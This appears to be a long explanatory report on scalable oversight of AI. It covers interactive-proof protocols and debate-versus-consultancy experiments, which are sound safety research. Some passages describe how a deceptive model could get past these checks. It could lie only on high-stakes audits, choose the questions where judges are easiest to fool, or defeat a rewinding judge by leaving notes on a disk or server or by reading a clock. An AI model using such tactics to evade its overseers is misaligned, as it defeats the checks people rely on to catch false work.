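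The judge can in principle do without Bob if it knows exactly which computation Alice was supposed to carry out. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that one prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE, the same class that OpenAI's debate theorem covers.

In the debate about prime numbers, for example, Alice claimed 15 primes in the lower half and 11 in the upper half, which has only 10. Bob knew which half to attack, but a judge working alone would have to guess which half to check at every split.

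An interactive proof gives the judge far more than two options. Put the lower half at $x = 0$ and the upper half at $x = 1$, and draw a straight line through the two counts. Alice's line is $15 - 4x$, and the true line is $15 - 5x$. Two different straight lines meet at most once, in this case at $x = 0$. The judge now picks $x$ at random from a million possible values, say 7,041, and asks Alice to defend her line's value there. She is committed to −28,149, and the true value is −35,190. Her false count has become a false claim about a strange mixture of the two halves, which the judge splits again in the same way. At each split she escapes only if he happens to pick the crossing point, a chance of one in a million. (Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime and use curves, which can cross in a few more places.)

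At the end, the judge has to work out one value himself, at a point that mixes many numbers together. He can do this if he has the computation as a formula, because he can replace "A and B" with $A \times B$ and "not A" with $1 - A$, and then put in 7,041 as easily as 0 or 1.

### Why human judgment is different

That last step fails when the computation depends on human judgment, because these proofs treat human judgment as an oracle and the judge has no formula for it. A person can say whether a particular study has clear flaws, but not how flawed a mixture of 7,041 parts of one study and −7,040 parts of another would be.

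A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees still hold when all the parties can consult any given oracle. OpenAI's debate theorem relativizes because Bob steers the argument towards a single real question that a person can answer, but IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give another reason to want this property: nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, so a guarantee shouldn't depend on how they work inside.

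### One wrong answer in a million

No method with a single prover can work for every task that uses an oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for the random oracle model (ROM), in which the oracle's answers are random and nobody can predict one from the others. For any number of steps $t$, some computations of that length can be verified only if the number of questions the judge asks the oracle grows in proportion to $t$, so checking the result takes about as many questions as doing the task.

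For example, suppose a task involves a million yes-or-no judgments, and the result is whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so changing any one judgment changes the result. Alice picks one judgment at random, pretends that it went the other way, and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest prover would. If the judge checks 10,000 of the judgments, he has a 1% chance of checking the one she changed. The rest of the time, he sees what an honest prover would have shown him if that judgment really had gone the other way, so if he accepts honest proofs, he has to accept this one too.

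Alice can play the honest prover's part through any number of rounds, so longer conversations don't help, and the theorem of Barbara and colleagues covers interactive protocols. She needs no more computing power than an honest prover, so the theorem still applies if the judge only wants protection against liars with limited resources.

An honest Bob would solve the problem at once by pointing to the judgment Alice changed, but without him, nobody tells the judge where to look.

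### Spot checks

Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility by restricting the tasks. They call a computation *$\varepsilon$-robust* if its result stays the same whenever up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The odd-or-even task has no robustness at all. A majority vote in which 70% say yes has plenty, because about 20% of the votes would have to change before the result did. (Li and colleagues limit the sensitivity of arguments in debate for much the same reason.)

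If Alice reports a false result for a 5%-robust computation, more than 5% of the answers behind it must be wrong. The probability that 59 random checks all miss them is less than

$$(1 - 0.05)^{59} \approx 0.049$$

So the judge catches her at least 95% of the time. The number of checks he needs depends on the robustness, so 59 are enough whether the task involves ten thousand judgments or a billion. With a robustness of 1% he needs 299 checks, and with 0.1% about 3,000.

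The judge also has to make sure that Alice can't move her lies around and that her answers really lead to her result. The simplest protocol in Chen and colleagues' paper does this in four steps:

1. Alice carries out the whole task and lists every question she put to the oracle, with the answers.
2. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, calculated with a cryptographic hash function. She can later reveal any single entry and prove that it was on the list.
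3. She proves that these questions and answers lead to the result she claims. The list supplies all the answers, so this step involves no oracle and older proof methods work.
4. The judge picks entries at random, Alice reveals them, and he puts those questions to the oracle himself.

Alice must fix her list before she learns which questions the judge has selected. Otherwise, she would answer those questions truthfully and put all her lies elsewhere. The fingerprint enforces this order. Without the third step, she could submit a truthful list and announce the wrong result.

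### Liars with limited and unlimited power

The fingerprint binds only a liar with limited computing power. It is much shorter than the list, so many lists share the same fingerprint, and a prover with unlimited power could find two of them and switch. Theorists call a protocol that relies on this limit *computationally sound*. A *statistically sound* protocol works against liars with any amount of computing power.

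Chen and colleagues have statistically sound protocols for robust tasks too. The difficult case is a task whose later questions depend on earlier answers, as when a reviewer reads a study in full only if someone has judged its abstract relevant. Alice could choose between several slightly false versions of the early answers, depending on which later answers the judge asks about. To prevent this, the protocol requires her to start by sending a checksum for each layer of questions. The checksums come from error-correcting codes, so two different lists of answers that are both close to the true one never have the same checksum.

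The stronger guarantee requires more resources. The number of questions to the oracle grows with the number of layers, and the judge's computing time grows with the size of the task. For a million judgments and a robustness of 5%, that time includes a term of 50,000 multiplied by the depth of the computation. A machine can do this work, so human reviewers still have a modest workload. With fingerprints, the judge's time depends mainly on the length of the input and on $1/\varepsilon$.

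A developer who fears deception has good reason to accept the overhead of the stronger version, because the model that might be lying may be better at mathematics than the people who chose the hash function. Guan and colleagues warn that AI is putting assumptions about what is hard to compute under growing scrutiny. One of their examples is a pair of AI-generated preprints from October 2026, still under review, that argue against the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are. Another is an algorithm that, if those preprints are right, solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time. Much of today's cryptography depends on that problem being hard. Both examples make it less comfortable to base oversight on assumptions about what a model can't compute, although neither is an attack on the hash functions in Chen and colleagues'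 protocol.

### Oracles with a hidden pattern

Chen and colleagues need no robustness if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and the judge can ask for its value at any point, including the strange mixtures from the prime-number example. The judge then asks only one question.

Alice commits to two polynomials, $G$ for her questions and $F$ for the answers, so that $G(1)$ is her first question and $F(1)$ its answer. She proves that these questions and answers produce her result. The judge then picks a random point $u$, asks her for $G(u)$ and $F(u)$, and checks with one query that the oracle's answer to $G(u)$ is $F(u)$. If even one answer in a million is false, $F$ differs from the true polynomial almost everywhere, just as Alice's line differed from the true line, so checking one random point is almost certain to expose her. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns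 random oracles, which have no such pattern.

People can't answer questions about mixtures, so the method is of little use for human judgment. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, such as a copy of the web, and any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But computing a single value between the entries generally means reading the whole database, so the judge would need someone he trusts to supply that value. The protocol also relies on cryptography and is only computationally sound.

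### Rewinding the model

Alice's commitments stop her from adapting her answers to the judge's questions. Guan and colleagues achieve the same thing by letting the judge save an AI model's state and restore it later, which can't be done with a human witness.

In their *rewindable interactive proof*, Alice works out her long list but doesn't send it. The judge saves her state, asks for entry 12, notes the answer, restores the saved state and asks for entry 7,305. She has no memory of the first question, so she gives the answer she would have given if he had asked only about entry 7,305. Each entry therefore has exactly one answer, and together these answers form a fixed list that the judge can spot-check as before, even though Alice never sent it.

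The protocol needs no cryptography, and unlimited computing power doesn't help a liar. Alice has at most a 1/3 chance of getting a false result through one run, and at most a 1 in 59,049 chance of getting it through ten, provided the judge restores her to her starting state before each run. With a robustness of 5%, each run takes 36 questions to the oracle. The judge does much less computing than in Chen and colleagues' statistically sound protocols, though he first has to process a description of the task. He can reuse the result for later inputs.

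The guarantee breaks if Alice can store anything somewhere the judge doesn't rewind. If she can leave a note on a disk or a web server, she can look up which entries he has already seen and adjust the others to match. The saved state also has to include her source of random numbers. She could even use a clock to estimate how many questions had come before. A judge could probably meet these conditions for a model in a sealed virtual machine. Meeting them would be much harder for an agent that browses the web or shares a code repository with other agents, because restoring the model doesn't restore everything it has changed.

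Guan and colleagues tested how much computation the protocol requires on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that receives only six bright pixels of an image and predicts the digit, correctly for 59.4% of random selections. The task was to give it many such selections from one image and report whether most of its predictions matched a given digit. They varied the number of selections from 256 to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million).

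The judge needed a median of about 76 questions to the oracle at every task size, whereas running the largest task directly takes 67 million. The number stayed the same because robustness did not change with size. About 31% of the answers would have had to change to alter a result, so each check misses with a probability of about 0.69, and about 77 checks push the chance that all of them miss below one in two trillion. On the largest task, the judge's computer took about an eighth as long as a direct run, while the prover took about 59 times as long. Those times are for an oracle that answers very quickly by looking its answers up in a table. If a person or a large model had to answer every question, the saving in questions would matter far more.

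Only honest provers took part, so the experiment measured the resources the protocol requires but did not test its protection against lying, which rests on the proof. Guan and colleagues also selected 50 images on which the vote was lopsided enough to be robust. They acknowledge that a judge without a prover could have estimated such a simple majority by sampling about as many selections. A prover becomes useful when the task processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which the task in this experiment did not do.

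### When the person checking makes mistakes

In all these protocols, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption in their work on people reviewing a language model's claims. Their conference organiser can misread a timetable or compare the wrong two rooms.

Before the conversation starts, the organiser writes a complete list of requirements for the schedule, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check adds to a running evidence score, and the organiser accepts the schedule if the score reaches a threshold before the review time runs out, and rejects it otherwise.

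How much a passed check counts for depends on two numbers. Let $q$ be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. Even if every botched check ends in a pass, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

The score starts at 1 and changes only when the model passes a check, which multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. If the organiser accepts a claim only when the score reaches $1/\delta$, the probability of accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$, however clever or eloquent the model's answers are.

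Suppose a bad schedule breaks at least 5% of the requirements, and the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting one. An organiser who makes no mistakes needs 59 passes. One who gets 98% of the checks right needs 60, so occasional mistakes barely weaken the protection against lies. But a single mistake may be enough to reject a good schedule. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule falls to $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%, even if the model answers every question properly. Raising it to 90% would require the organiser to make no more than about one mistake in 570 checks.

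It is natural to follow up a suspicious answer, but the model's answers can steer the follow-up questions away from the problem. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-ups as long as random checks continue at a rate the organiser fixes in advance. Their calculation assumes that the follow-ups might catch nothing, so if half of the questions are random, a perfect checker needs 119 passes instead of 59. This is stricter than ordinary consultancy, in which the judge asks whatever seems useful and then forms an opinion.

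Several small checks can work better than one complete check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of verifying the product of two matrices. The reviewer can redo the whole multiplication, which would be conclusive if people never made mistakes. Or the reviewer can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With the same total effort, five of these checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person, and halving the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication lowers its figure to 3.4%. No people took part in the study, and a second language model acted as the reviewer in its simulations. The answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the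 rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### What dropping the opponent costs

The table compares the protocols. Here $\varepsilon$ is the robustness of the task.

| Protocol | Liar it withstands | Questions to the oracle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with fingerprints | Limited computing power | About $2/\varepsilon$ per run | A robust task |
| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | Any | Roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ and to the number of layers | A robust task |
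| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | Limited computing power | 1 | An oracle that is a low-degree polynomial |
| Guan and colleagues | Any that the judge can fully rewind | About $1.8/\varepsilon$ per run | A robust task and control of the prover's machine |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any | None; a person carries out the checks | A known chance that each check exposes a false claim |

None of the protocols involves a side gap, since there is no second side, and three of them place no limit on the liar's computing power. But four of the five need either errors widespread enough for random checks to find or an oracle with a very particular structure. Zhang and colleagues' protocol can run when errors are rare, but it may take too long. If a schedule has 400 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser needs about 1,200 random checks to be 95% confident of finding it, while checking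 every requirement in turn takes at most 400.

Many of the tasks people want overseen look like that schedule. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a long legal contract in which people must judge whether every passage is correct. If it has 200 passages, one bad passage makes the contract bad, so the robustness is less than 0.5%. They suggest that redundancy could make such tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered human errors, but a liar can choose where to put her false answers. If five people judge each passage, Alice only has to falsify three of the 1,000 answers to make one bad passage look good. The judge would have to check about 630 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one of the three. Guan and colleagues' example, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the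 company has broken, has a similar weakness because a single email might decide the question.

The protocols for oracle tasks also need a written description of the task, including which questions go to people and how to combine their answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify work that the judge doesn't know how to specify. The guarantee covers only the result of following the description. If the manager defines the audit as asking reviewers a fixed set of questions about every function in the program, an honest Alice will still miss any hole those questions don't reveal.

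The best candidates are probably tasks that combine many judgments in a complicated way but don't depend heavily on any one of them. A review of hundreds of studies on caffeine and learning could qualify if its final estimate barely changes when a few studies are removed. Chen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to find out which realistic tasks are robust enough. The manager's audit doesn't qualify as it stands. Fifty-nine spot checks could support the claim that reviewers would approve at least 95% of the program's functions, but a single security hole in the rest would make the program unsafe.

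## Experiments comparing two equal debaters with a single adviser

Experiments on oversight usually compare two copies of a model arguing for opposite answers with one copy arguing alone. Unlike the judge in the proofs, the judge in these experiments reads everything the advisers write, so a persuasive adviser can win with a bad case.

Whether judges do better with two debaters or a single adviser depends on who picks the adviser's answer. If the experimenter makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, judges usually do better with two debaters. If the adviser picks its own answer and is usually right, judges often do just as well with the adviser alone, except on questions it gets wrong. Much of the evidence comes from early experiments, run in 2023 and 2024 with models that are now several generations old.

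### A story the judge can't read

Khan and colleagues took their questions from science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Readers with unlimited time had all answered these questions correctly, and the wrong option in each debate was the most tempting wrong answer. The advisers could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge, who couldn't see the story, was told to trust only verified quotations. Debaters had up to 150 words per round and consultants up to 300, so the judge had about the same amount to read in both protocols.

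Their measure of accuracy has equal sides built into it. For a debater $D$ and a judge $J$, it is the share of correct verdicts when $D$ debates a copy of itself:

$$\alpha(D, J) = \alpha(D, D, J)$$

The main results come from GPT-4-Turbo advisers using the best of sixteen drafts.

| Judge | No adviser | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

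The model judge learned very little from the consultant. Its score of 54% means the judge sided with the consultant only about 8 percentage points more often when the consultant was right than when the consultant was wrong. For the human judges the difference was about 56 points, but they still did better with two debaters. Letting the human judges question the debaters after each round did not change their accuracy.

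As the number of drafts increased, consultants became more convincing and the model judge's accuracy fell. Consultants defending the wrong answer gained the most. Khan and colleagues suggest that models tuned on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so choosing among many drafts mainly helps them find better ways to deceive. In debate, the same procedure made the judge more accurate because it helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. But both debaters always received the same number of drafts, so these matches don't show what happens when only the dishonest side improves.

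The human judges' mistakes suggest that the honest side's skill matters a great deal. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, it hadn't responded properly to its opponent. In consultancy, the most common problem, found in 74% of the wrong verdicts, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. A weaker honest debater would presumably miss more of the important passages, so the same judge would reach more wrong verdicts.

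Much of the benefit came from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues let the advisers argue but not quote, the model judge became less accurate. The judge did better when the advisers could quote but not argue than when they could do both, because the dishonest side could no longer explain the evidence away. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct. The manager could check that a quoted line appears in the audited program, but would still need someone to explain what the line does.

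An earlier experiment, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), used the same kind of story to compare people and a language model as advisers. The people recruited included members of New York University's debate team. With people as advisers, human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 in those roles, the judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people therefore seemed to help judges in debate and hurt them in consultancy, although the scores with GPT-4 don't differ significantly from those with people.

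GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended one, but only 60% of the time when a person did. Michael and colleagues always replaced both human debaters with copies of GPT-4, so they didn't vary the difference in strength between the honest and dishonest sides either.

### Questions with nothing hidden

Hiding a story from the judge guarantees that the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In the audit, by contrast, the manager has the whole program but can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap, using nine sets of 128 questions each. Three sets came with an article that only the advisers could read. Five hid nothing from the judge and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The ninth combined text with images.

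When Kenton and colleagues assigned the answers, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of question. Assigned answers make consultancy a weak baseline, and a judge who answers without help is a harder one to beat. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate beat this harder baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after reading a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

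Some of these failures came mainly from the judge. Kenton and colleagues read twelve logic-puzzle debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. In eleven of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. A stronger honest debater wouldn't necessarily have helped in those cases, because the judge already had the correct objection and didn't use it.

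In an October 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues studied human judges who began with an opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably choose the second. About half of the participants began with a false belief of this kind about the general subject. All participants picked a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then picked again.

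| Protocol | Participants | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 57% | 73% |

After a debate, 21% of participants had moved from the wrong statement to the right one, and only 4% had moved the other way. After a consultancy, 20% had moved to the right statement and 23% to the wrong one. Consultancy made participants much more confident without making them more accurate, which is a problem if they have to approve a safety audit.

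The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but that test compares people's final answers with their own earlier ones, not debate with consultancy. In the debate group, 53 of 92 people finished with the right answer, against 39 of 80 in the consultancy group. A simple test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The pattern of switching is better evidence for debate than the final scores are.

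Even after a debate, judges in the newer experiment were right only 58% of the time, far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. But Khan and colleagues had trained and selected their judges, and their debaters could show verified passages from a story. The newer experiment's debaters had no such text to quote, and many of its judges had to give up a belief rather than form a new one. Among judges who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement.

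Model judges gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues asked them the questions without first instructing them to hold a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debate and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48% after debate. Carro and colleagues think that debate may help most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The larger models probably had many of the facts already, so debate had less to add and could still lead them away from a correct answer. This fits the weak results Kenton and colleagues found on questions where no information was hidden from the judge.

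Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate in this experiment, so only the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge varied. The results are useful evidence about how people and models respond to two equally able advisers, but they don't show whether an older model would be good enough to oppose a newer one.

### When the adviser picks its own answer

A deployed model would normally give the answer it thinks is correct, and it would usually be right. Kenton and colleagues simulated this without running new conversations. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each question directly. For open consultancy, they kept only the existing consultancies in which the model had happened to defend the same answer. For open debate, they took the existing debates and treated the copy defending that answer as if it had chosen its side, and called it the *protagonist*.

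The model chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges found the model about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. They rejected its wrong answers much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, although they also rejected more of its correct ones.

These differences partly cancel out in the overall scores. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, while weaker judges did worse with debate. From these scores alone, one could reasonably conclude that the opponent adds nothing.

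The overall score depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which the adviser's answer is correct, $a$ the judge's accuracy on those questions, and $b$ the judge's accuracy on the rest. In open debate, the protagonist's answer counts as the advice. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1 - q)\,b$$

Suppose $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.15$ in consultancy, while $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.65$ in debate. These figures are invented, but they follow the general pattern of the open-role results. The table shows what happens as the adviser becomes more reliable, and also includes a judge who always believes the adviser.

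| Share of correct advice ($q$) | Consultancy | Debate | Always believing the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| 0.88 | 85% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 85% | 99% |

Debate wins by 20 points at $q = 0.5$ and loses by about 3 at $q = 0.88$, although $a$ and $b$ are the same in every row. Assigned-answer experiments set $q$ to 0.5 by design, so a large lead for debate there is compatible with a tie or a small loss when the adviser chooses. The tie comes at the value of $q$ where debate's advantage on wrong advice exactly makes up for its disadvantage on correct advice:

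$$q = \frac{0.65 - 0.15}{(0.65 - 0.15) + (0.95 - 0.85)} = \frac{5}{6}$$

In every row except the first, the judge who always believes the adviser scores higher than either protocol. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues pointed out this weakness of overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Rejecting a sound audit delays the company, while accepting a false one could release a dangerous program. With the invented figures and $q = 0.88$, a judge who switches from consultancy to debate catches 6 more wrong answers per 100 questions and rejects about 9 more correct ones. Debate is therefore better if accepting a wrong answer is more than about one and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct one. At $q = 0.99$, it would have to be about twenty times as bad, which seems likely for a serious security hole.

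Two copies of a model have the same ability, but they aren't quite equal in open debate. When the protagonist is wrong, its honest opponent has to defend an answer that the same model rejected when it answered alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues found in 2025 that models were less persuasive when they argued against their own judgment on moral and opinion questions. If the same holds for factual questions, the judges caught wrong answers despite the honest side's disadvantage. Kenton and colleagues didn't measure that disadvantage, and their open-role comparisons never pair a stronger debater with a weaker one.

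### How people check an adviser that is usually right

All of the judges in those open-role comparisons were language models. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with people. In the first, 192 participants each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could talk to GPT-3.5 Turbo before giving a final answer. The researchers had put the questions to the model directly beforehand, and it had answered three of each participant's four correctly. Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a single-round debate.

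Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had read arguments for both answers scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved. On questions the model had got wrong, however, those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs more caution than a result they had set out to test. Still, it matches what Kenton and colleagues saw with model judges, where hearing the other side helped when the adviser was wrong but had almost no benefit on average.

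The second experiment, also reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer to each one and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 36 of the 48. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

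The list didn't help participants, who were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Accepting every answer would again have given 75%. People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before, even when the answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a reason to believe it. Experts who looked at the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

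This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. It is a particular problem for a judge who, like the manager, sees the adviser's answer first. A well-written false audit contains hundreds of true statements, and each one the manager confirms makes the audit look more credible.

Recchia and colleagues also suggest that in some earlier experiments with more optimistic results, people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and believed the model when they didn't. In one of these, a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts of the general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were right more often. This strategy raises accuracy as long as people know things the model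 doesn't, but it doesn't help them notice when the model is wrong about something they don't know.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser. The October 2026 experiment isn't such a test, because the researchers assigned the answers its consultants defended. Recchia and colleagues also didn't vary the side gap. Their main experiment had no opponent, and their first experiment didn't use models of different strength to argue for the two answers.

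### An adviser that chooses when to lie

Every wrong answer in these experiments came from an adviser that was either sincerely mistaken or following instructions. A deceptive model could give correct answers for months and lie only when it had something to gain. An average over honest mistakes poorly predicts how a judge would do against such a model, because the model can influence both $q$ and $b$.

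Suppose the company's model writes 1,000 audits, 990 of them correct, and lies in the ten that matter most to it. With the same invented figures as before, consultancy gives the right verdict on 94% of the audits and debate on 85%. But consultancy catches only one or two of the ten lies, while debate catches six or seven. If the company chose its protocol by overall accuracy, it would choose consultancy and miss eight or nine of the ten lies, and a long record of correct answers would make that choice look even better.

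The figure for $b$ would also change, because it is an average over questions and a liar can choose the questions on which the judge is easiest to fool. For instance, a debate judge with $b = 0.65$ might catch 90% of false answers on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. A model that lies only on the second half would succeed 60% of the time. Even when a model makes honest mistakes, $b$ depends on which questions it gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when a consultant had chosen its wrong answer than when it had received one at random, probably because models make their own mistakes on harder questions.

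People also catch honest mistakes in ways that might not work on a liar. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave the right answer 72 times on questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo had originally got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model itself argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. A model that was trying to deceive them would have a reason to avoid contradicting itself. The dishonest consultants that Khan and colleagues studied often stayed consistent by quoting passages that seemed to support their answer and avoiding those that would have disproved it.

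A deliberate lie could be easier for an opponent to expose than an honest mistake. If the newer model is wrong about the audit, a second copy probably shares the error and has to argue for a conclusion it doesn't believe. If the newer model is hiding a security hole, a second copy with the same information would also know about it and could show the manager the line of code. This is an advantage of using a copy, provided the copy is willing to argue honestly. An older, weaker model might be more willing but unable to find the hole, and none of the accuracy figures in these experiments comes from a debate with such an opponent.

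## Experiments in which one side is stronger than the other

The debaters in the previous section were equally strong, so those debates don't show what happens when an older, weaker model argues against a false audit. Other experiments have paired unequal debaters, mostly to rank them, and their results give a rough idea of how often a judge sides with a dishonest debater that is stronger than its opponent.

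### A tournament between unequal debaters

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters in which no debater faced a copy of itself. The debaters were versions of four language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Versions of the same model differed only in how they polished their arguments. Some used the best of up to 32 drafts, and others revised a draft after a critic model commented on it. Each debater played four matches, for a total of 40. In every match, the two debaters argued over 291 questions, swapping answers so that each defended both sides. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

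Most of the matches were close because the tournament used the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar results. In 29 of the 40 matches, the winner won fewer than 60% of the debates.

A few matches were very uneven, though, and their win rates limit how accurate the judge can have been. In one, GPT-4-Turbo used the best of 32 drafts and won 81.9% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo, which used the best of eight. That figure appears to be an average over both answers. Even if GPT-4-Turbo won every debate in which it had the correct answer, it must have won at least 63.8% of those in which it had the incorrect one, or the average would be lower. So when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the honest side, the judge was right at most 36.2% of the time. In general, if the stronger debater's average win rate is $w$, the judge's accuracy when the weaker debater is honest is at most

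$$2(1 - w)$$

The table applies this limit to the five most uneven matches.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Judge's accuracy when the weaker debater is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, revised draft | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 86.5% | At most 27% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of four and revised | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of two | 82.9% | At most 34% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of eight | 81.9% | At most 36% |
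| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 77.4% | At most 45% |
| Claude 2.1, best of four and revised | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | 72.5% | At most 55% |

In four of the 40 matches, the judge sided with a stronger liar more than half the time. The tournament had a different purpose, but these matches are the most direct evidence about a stronger liar in any of the experiments described here. In the fourth row, both debaters are GPT-3.5-Turbo and have read the story, and writing sixteen drafts instead of one was enough for the dishonest one to win most of the time.

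The result also depends on the judge. Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to two weaker judges. In the match that GPT-4-Turbo had won 81.9% of the time, its win rate fell to 74.7% with Claude 2.1 as the judge and to 69.6% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The weaker judges responded less to differences in skill, but that doesn't make them safer, because they were also less accurate when the debaters were copies of the same model.

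### Estimating accuracy from ratings

The ratings from the tournament make it possible to estimate the judge's accuracy for other gaps in skill. Let $E^C$ be a debater's rating with the correct answer and $E^I$ its rating with the incorrect one. If debater 1 is honest and debater 2 is dishonest, the predicted probability that the judge picks the correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2^I - E_1^C)/400}}$$

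The model judge's accuracy of 76% in debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo corresponds to a correct-side advantage of

$$400 \log_{10} \frac{0.76}{0.24} \approx 200 \text{ points}$$

Suppose that the newer model in the audit is more skilled than the older one by a fixed number of points, whichever answer it defends, and that each model is 200 points stronger when it defends the truth.

| Newer model's lead in skill | Judge is right when the newer model is honest | Judge is right when the newer model lies |
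|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 76% |
| 200 points | 91% | 50% |
| 400 points | 97% | 24% |
| 600 points | 99% | 9% |

A lead of 200 points cancels the advantage of telling the truth, and a lead of 400 points reverses it.

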